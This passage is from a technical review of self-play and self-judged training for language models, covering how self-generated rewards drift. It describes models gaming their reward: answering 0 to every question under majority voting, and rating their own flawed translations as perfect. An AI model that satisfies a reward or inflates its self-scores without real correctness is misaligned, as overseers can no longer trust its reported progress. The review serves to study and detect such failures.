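Temporal Self-Rewarding keeps the two answers far apart, while SPaR makes them as similar as possible. The two approaches seem contradictory but are compatible if what matters is how much of the difference concerns quality. A model learns nothing useful from two good answers that differ only in phrasing, however much they differ, but it learns something precise from a failed answer and its correction, even when they share most of their text. Using the initial model's answers makes the difference in quality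 large, but it also brings in every change of style since training began, which SPaR is designed to exclude. No published experiment compares the two approaches on the same model and prompts.

Wang and colleagues also ran SPIN on prompts from the same collection, with the dataset's answers as the references. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 5.96% after SFT to 5.28% after SPIN's first iteration and 4.72% after its second. Learning to imitate ordinary reference answers wouldn't be expected to improve a model's results against GPT-4 Turbo. A model that judges its own answers isn't limited to imitating the references, because it can learn to produce whatever its judge prefers.

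### When the model also writes the prompts

Self-judging still requires a supply of prompts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has the model write these too. The model acts as a Challenger, which writes prompts, when given a special instruction, and otherwise as a Solver, which answers them. The Solver is trained to earn a high reward and the Challenger to lower it, so the prompts should become harder as the answers improve. The reward can come from a program that checks the result or from a preference model.

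A Challenger that gains only from the Solver's failures can succeed by writing confused or impossible requests, since these also earn low rewards. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes two designs that reward questions of medium difficulty instead. Self-Questioning Language Models rewards questions that the Solver answers correctly some of the time, and SPICE rewards questions that produce a certain amount of variation in the Solver's answers. SPICE also takes its questions from existing documents, so the source text provides the correct answer.

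Methods that claim to need no data check answers in widely different ways. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model writes and solves programming tasks, and running the code determines whether the solution is right. R-Zero, by Huang, Yu and colleagues, has no such check and treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, so a mistake the Solver makes consistently counts as right. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching, and relies on the search results to tie questions and answers to something outside the model. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a Judge as a third role. "Zero data" in these titles refers only to the self-play stage. Absolute Zero, for example, starts from Qwen2.5-7B or its coding version, both already trained on a great deal of text and code.

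### Open-ended requests and checkable answers

Gains on open-ended requests rarely carry over to mathematics. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, not controlled for length, and GSM8K scores from the same runs. Each pair of figures gives the results before the first round of comparisons and after the last.

| Method and model | Judge | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, Llama 2 70B | the model itself | 9.9 to 20.4 | 60.3 to 57.7 |
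| SPPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 14.7 to 31.0 | 41.9 to 42.7 |
| SPPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 22.6 to 39.9 | 75.9 to 74.9 |
| Repeated DPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | PairRM | 14.7 to 23.4 | 41.9 to 32.3 |

After two self-judged rounds, Yuan and colleagues' model scored lower than it had after SFT on seven of nine standard benchmarks, and its average across all nine was 2.6 points lower. Their paper nevertheless says that the models mostly kept their abilities on such tests. Meta-Rewarding improved results in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval requests, but mathematics was among those that gained least. SPaR's average on four general tests, including GSM8K and a coding test, hardly changed during self-play. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it rose by 1.7 points in total, all from the initial SFT on GPT-4o-Mini's data.

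Yuan and colleagues blame the prompts, because Open Assistant contains few reasoning problems. That is plausible for their experiment but less so for SPPO, whose 60,000 prompts came from a wider range of sources. Another explanation is that the training judge and the test judge are both language models that score answers on relevance, clarity and completeness, so training toward one is likely to raise scores from the other. On GSM8K, however, a clear and complete solution gets no credit if its final number is wrong.

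Self-judged training improves results on IFEval, although a program marks that test too, so the gains aren't limited to open-ended tasks. Whether the training helps may depend on how hard the answers are for the model to check. Checking whether a story ends with a given sentence is much easier than writing the story, so the model can reliably catch its own failures. But finding the error in a mathematical solution may require the same ability the model lacked when it wrote the solution. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the poor results in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution separately, so it has less to check at a time.

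## How do self-generated signals drift or reinforce errors?

Self-play training drifts when the signal that ranks the answers rewards something other than quality, because each round trains on answers from the round before. With SPIN, a model can learn the style of the reference answers without their accuracy. A model that judges its own answers tends to favour its own style, and one that trains on majority votes becomes more likely to repeat the answers it already gives most often. In *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3's average score on five tests fell from 80.2 to 68.6 over five rounds of self-judged training.

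### Copying the manner of the references

The model's answers about Horsham took on the reference answer's manner before they included growth figures. The prompt contains only a question about how the town's economic growth compares with that of its neighbours. Before SPIN, the model replied that "the given material" showed Horsham growing significantly faster. After iteration 0, it opened with the reference answer's disclaimer about missing data, then described a diverse economy and named the drug company Novartis as a local employer. After iteration 1, it kept the disclaimer and gave no growth figures, but it cited reports from the Office for National Statistics and other sources for a list of the town's main industries. It also misspelled the town as "horsesham". After iteration 2, it cited the PwC report and gave the growth rates, then added a second disclaimer, about the effects of the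 pandemic.

The disclaimer appeared in the first round and stayed, while the unsupported claims changed each round and ended up more specific. This is probably because many reference answers contain much the same disclaimer, so many pairs push the model toward it, whereas an invented growth rate occurs in one answer to one prompt. Other reference answers state facts and figures. When one contains a fact the model hasn't learned, making that answer more probable trains the model to state facts of that kind, which it has to guess on a new prompt.

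The model did better on the Bonn question. The prompt contains all the information needed to answer it, so the model could get it right by reading more carefully. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that SPIN is safer for tasks where the prompt supplies the information than for questions that depend on what the model remembers.

The reference answer can also be wrong. For the Southampton question, it says buses have historically been the most popular way to commute. In most English cities outside London, far more people drive to work than take the bus, so the starting model was probably right to put cars first, even if it made up the percentages. SPIN trained the model to prefer the reference answer, and the next version put public transport first.

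Li and colleagues warn that the reward can overfit to misleading pairs. The bounded reward in their method, SPIF, limits how much one such pair can change the model. But they tested it on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, so the results don't show whether the model's written claims became more accurate.

Chen and colleagues don't report such a measurement for SPIN either. TruthfulQA is the closest they have, but it doesn't score the answers the model writes. They note that later answers in their written examples are more concise and closer to the references, which is what the training rewards. A better test would take a few hundred answers from each iteration and check every factual claim against a source.

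### A judge that favours its own writing

Style and accuracy also diverge when a model judges its own answers. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model criticises its answer, rewrites it, and keeps the rewrite only if it scores the rewrite higher. The model's weights never change, so any drift comes from the judging and rewriting alone. The paper defines self-bias as the average difference between the scores a model gives its own answers and their true scores.

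In the translation task, each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error subtracts 5, down to a minimum score of −25. A graduate student used these rules to score translations from Yoruba into English before any rewriting and after ten rounds of it. GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. According to the student's scores, none of the three models' translations measurably improved.

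The correct translation of one sentence said that a laboratory now had four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Two rewrites changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated" but left the mistranslation in place. The human score stayed at −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to 0, which means a perfect translation.

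The rewriting did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. Xu and colleagues also asked the models to paraphrase 100 translations by a different system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too low, and they rated their own paraphrases as improvements even though the quality had fallen. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge can reward familiar wording rather than quality.

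Self-rewarding training worsens the problem by choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. The table shows how the self-bias of three open models grew with the number of answers they chose from, again for Yoruba.

| Answers to choose from | LLaMA2-7B | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| 32 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

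Growing bias doesn't prove that the selection is harmful, because bias would grow even with a fair judge. Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge adds random errors of the same size. The best-scoring of four answers then scores about 1.46 above average, half from quality and half from luck. The best-scoring of 32 answers scores about 2.93 above average, with the same split. Going from four answers to 32 therefore doubles both the bias and the true gain, from 0.73 to 1.46. The evidence from refinement is more worrying, because scores rose there without any improvement in quality.

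Refinement did help where mistakes were easy to find. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to write a text using about 30 given words. It included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and 20% after around five rounds of refinement. But it still overestimated its progress, and the real gains then levelled off.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies: larger models and external feedback. Self-bias kept growing throughout the refinement in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2, but levelled off after the fifth round in the 70-billion version. The feedback came from InstructScore, a separate model that compares a translation with a correct one and reports the location, type and severity of each error, but doesn't supply corrections. With this feedback, all the models' translations improved. GPT-4 corrected its four rats to four-month-old mice in two rewrites, and the human score rose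 from −11 to −1. It had already been able to fix the sentence but hadn't detected the error. InstructScore had access to the correct translation, though, so the experiment shows that reliable feedback helps, but doesn't show how to do without it.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Whether a judge's mistakes have a pattern matters more than how often it is wrong. Two judges could each rank 70% of pairs correctly, one making its mistakes at random and the other always picking the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs.

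With the random judge, about 70 of every 100 labels favour the better answer, whatever the kind of pair. Chance can shift that share by 4 or 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 pairs, but by only about half a point in a sample of 10,000, so more data makes the right preference clearer. The wrong labels still weaken that preference. One exact DPO step with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whereas with perfect labels the odds could grow without limit.

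The length judge mislabels the 3,000 pairs in every 10,000 where the better answer is shorter. A million pairs would contain 300,000 wrong labels, all favoring the longer answer. The model can fit every label, right or wrong, by learning to write more. Repeated judging doesn't correct these errors, because the length judge gives the same verdict each time. After eleven votes on each pair, its majority is still right 70% of the time, while the random judge's majority is right 92% of the time if it makes fresh mistakes on each vote.

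Further rounds make this worse, because the 70% applies only to the original answers. Once training has padded all the answers, length is a weaker sign of quality, so the judge, which still prefers longer answers, is right less often. The length control in Meta-Rewarding guards against this pattern, but developers can add such a control only for patterns they already know about.

The figure of 70% is realistic. Wang and colleagues (not the group behind SPACE) found that their models ranked at most 70% of pairs correctly, both on their own answers and on a public test of judges. Most of their models scored answers by log-ratio reward relative to the initial model, because models of about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when given written instructions. When training makes an answer more probable, its score under this reward rises, so the next round makes it more probable still.

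Most of their training prompts came from the same five collections as the tests, but the answers were left out. The tests cover science questions, social situations and GSM8K. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.

| Method | After SFT | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged training | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

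The older Llama-2 did worse. Its average score fell from 49.4 to 40.1 in only two rounds of self-judged training. The average rose to 59.4 when an outside reward model ranked the answers instead, with help from the correct answers to the tasks. The rest of the procedure was the same, so the change of judge must account for nearly all of the 19-point difference.

CREAM tries to detect unreliable rankings without outside help. The model writes five answers to each prompt, which makes ten possible pairs. The current model and the one from the previous round both rank the answers, and the consistency rate, C, is the share of the ten pairs that they put in the same order. If two answers are about equally good, the two models may well order them differently, and the new model shouldn't learn a strong preference from them. The loss is therefore a mixture:

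loss = C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the two answers swapped)

At C = 0.9, this loss is lowest when the model gives the higher-ranked answer a 90% chance of being the better one. This happens at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Plain self-judging was inconsistent. After the first round, the new model ordered only 39% of answer pairs the same way as its predecessor, so it reversed more pairs than it kept. The two models agreed on both the best and the worst answer for 3% of prompts, compared with 5% for random picks. CREAM raised agreement to 73% of pairs and 19% of prompts in the same comparison.

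Wang and colleagues also tested whether gentler training alone would have the same effect. After two rounds, the average was 81.3 both when they cut the ordinary loss to a quarter of its weight and when they set a fixed consistency rate by hand. CREAM, which measures the rate, averaged 83.4. This suggests that measuring the rate helps, although each figure seems to come from a single run.

It is less clear that CREAM works for the reason its designers give. The published algorithm averages C over all prompts and applies that one value to the whole round, so the loss doesn't single out the doubtful pairs. When C is below 0.5, the loss gives more weight to the swapped order than to the model's own ranking. One of the paper's tables lists an average C of 0.39 for the first round of training, which Wang and colleagues call acceptable. If training used that value, the first round mostly taught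 the model to go against its own ranking, yet the model's average score still rose by 1.5 points.

CREAM can reduce the harm from random mistakes but not from a consistent bias, because it measures a judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. A judge that always picks the longer answer has a consistency rate of 1, so CREAM would treat its preferences as fully reliable.

### Training on a majority vote

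When questions have short final answers, a model can choose among its answers by majority vote instead of judging them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the usual loop. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the provisional label, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match it. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions.

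*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of 200 questions. On each of another 100, it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. By the end of training, its overall accuracy has risen from 53% to 67%, but it gets the last 100 questions wrong every time, when it used to get each of them right 40% of the time.

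That calculation treats each question separately. A real model uses the same weights for all of them, so it can also reach agreement by giving the same answer to everything. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-3B doing this after 846 steps of training on science questions. One problem asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel, and the model derived the right formula, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

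*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same habit of answering 0 after correct reasoning. The accuracy of the provisional labels rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero. The reward had quickly reached its maximum, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought training was succeeding.

The remedy in that paper makes it harder for the model to agree with itself without being correct. One version adds rephrased copies of the questions, and another takes its labels from a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. Both trained stably where voting collapsed, and the first usually did better than voting, whether voting used the original questions, the rephrased ones or both. Neither rules out in principle the shortcut of giving every question the same answer, since a model that answers 0 to every question also answers 0 to every rephrased one. They seem to work by keeping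 the labels accurate enough for long enough that the model doesn't learn the shortcut.

Results as recent as October 2026 have not settled when rewards from majority voting can replace checking against correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when they can, but describes the question as unsettled. It also cites work in which models improved with rewards unrelated to correctness, or because they had already seen the test questions. A gain from majority voting therefore needs a comparison with a run that uses random rewards.

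### When can a model learn from its own judgments?

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* predicts that majority voting will give a useful signal as long as the generation-verification gap stays positive in every round. This gap is the accuracy of the answers a model selects by its own checking, minus the accuracy of its answers without selection.

Suppose a model answers a question with two possible answers five times and takes the majority vote. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, 8 points more than a single attempt. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time, 8 points less. The procedure is the same in both cases, and distinguishing them requires the correct answer.

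When the gap is positive, training teaches the model to do in one attempt what previously took five attempts and a vote. Researchers call this sharpening, because it concentrates probability on answers the model already favours. The gains end once sharpening makes all five attempts agree, because the vote then selects the same answer a single attempt would have given, and every attempt earns the same reward. The model learns nothing more from that question, even if the agreed answer is wrong.

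Sharpening can't supply an answer that the model almost never gives. If the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time, that answer has only a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, and it would almost never win a vote among them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites evidence that reinforcement learning may mostly sharpen existing behaviour unless training also broadens what the model tries.

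The size of the gap depends on the task. It was positive when GPT-3.5 looked for missing words, which are much easier to spot than to include in a sentence. For the Yoruba translations, it was close to zero until InstructScore did the checking. Self-judged training fits this pattern, since models improved at following explicit instructions but hardly at all in mathematics.

SPIN doesn't need the model to judge answers, because it always prefers the reference answer from the dataset. The accuracy of its labels therefore depends on how often the reference answer really is better. That might be nine pairs in ten at the start, but a model that had caught up with the references would write the better answer in about half the pairs. As SPIN succeeds, its labels become less reliable as judgments of quality. The mistakes do little harm if they cancel out over many pairs. They do more if the references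 still differ from the model's answers in some regular feature of style, because that feature is then most of what the model can learn from the pairs.

### Loss of variety

Training for agreement makes a model's answers less varied. In the *Co-rewarding* experiments, majority voting led to short answers, while rewarding correct answers led to longer ones as the model explored ways to solve the problem. A third method rewarded the model for being confident about each token, and the model ended up repeating a few tokens until it reached the length limit.

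Variety can also shrink without any reward for agreement, because a model trains on samples of its own answers. Suppose a model answers the Bonn question "no" half the time, and each new version learns to match ten answers from the previous one. Those ten might include six "no" answers, so the next version starts from 60%. At first, two answers sampled from the model differ 50% of the time. That figure falls by a tenth each round on average, to about 17% after ten rounds. Eventually one of the answers is missing from a sample, and later versions can't recover it.

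This is a simple case of model collapse, the gradual loss of rarer content in models that learn from other models' output. The usual reply is that collapse happens only if each round replaces the original data with generated data. If ten original answers, five of them "no", stay in the training set beside the ten generated ones, chance errors fade instead of adding up. The share of "no" answers then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 9 points, however many rounds there are.

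SPIN keeps the reference answers in every round and never trains the model to imitate generated answers. If the model stops giving an answer that the references still contain, the next round makes that answer more probable. The literature on model collapse is therefore a poor guide to SPIN, although it applies directly to methods that use SFT on selected generated answers.

SPIN can still lose variety in other ways. Each prompt has only one reference answer, so the data don't show how much good answers to that prompt would vary. The references also come from one family of models and share its habits. When λ is small, the exact update overshoots, leaving too little probability for those models' less common answers. Chen and colleagues don't report any measure of variety, so it is unknown how much variety their runs lost.

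### Checks that reveal drift

Detecting drift requires a measure that the training doesn't optimise, because the training reward and the model's own scores can both reach their maximum while accuracy falls.

| Check after each round | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New questions that a person or program marks | falling accuracy | skills that the questions don't cover |
| Average answer length | a judge that rewards length | other habits of style |
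| Variety among several answers to one prompt | convergence on a single answer | varied answers that are all wrong |
| Agreement with an outside judge | a preference for the model's own writing | faults that both judges share |
| Probability of reference answers to unused prompts | probability moving away from good answers | mistakes in the references |

The most important safeguard is a test with correct answers, which a developer can use to decide when to stop. In the experiment with Llama-3, self-judged training peaked after one round. A developer who tested every round and kept the best model would have ended with an average of 81.0 instead of 68.6. The average fell by only 0.3 points in the second round and 1.4 in the third before the large losses began, so it is worth running one round past an apparent peak to confirm it. Because the best of several noisy results is partly luck, the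 final score should come from a second set of questions.

Open-ended answers need some human evaluation, but not much. The human annotation in Xu and colleagues' study took six hours in total, and it was enough to show that the models' rising scores for their own translations were false. The annotator should not know which round each answer came from. Checking factual claims separately from overall quality would also catch a case like Horsham, where an invented report could get a good overall mark for its careful tone.

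The probability of the reference answers has to be measured on prompts outside the training set, because a model can raise the probability of references it trained on by memorising them. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens keeps long answers from dominating the average. SPIN's loss allows the probability of reference answers to fall even while the margins between the answers look good, and this check can reveal that fall.

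When the model is the judge, measuring its consistency between rounds takes almost no extra work. In CREAM's run on Llama-3, the average consistency rate fell from 0.92 in the second round of training to 0.81 in the fifth, when the average test score was almost a point below its peak. A falling rate is a reason to look at the other checks, but they are still needed when the rate is high, because a model with a fixed bias will judge with perfect consistency.
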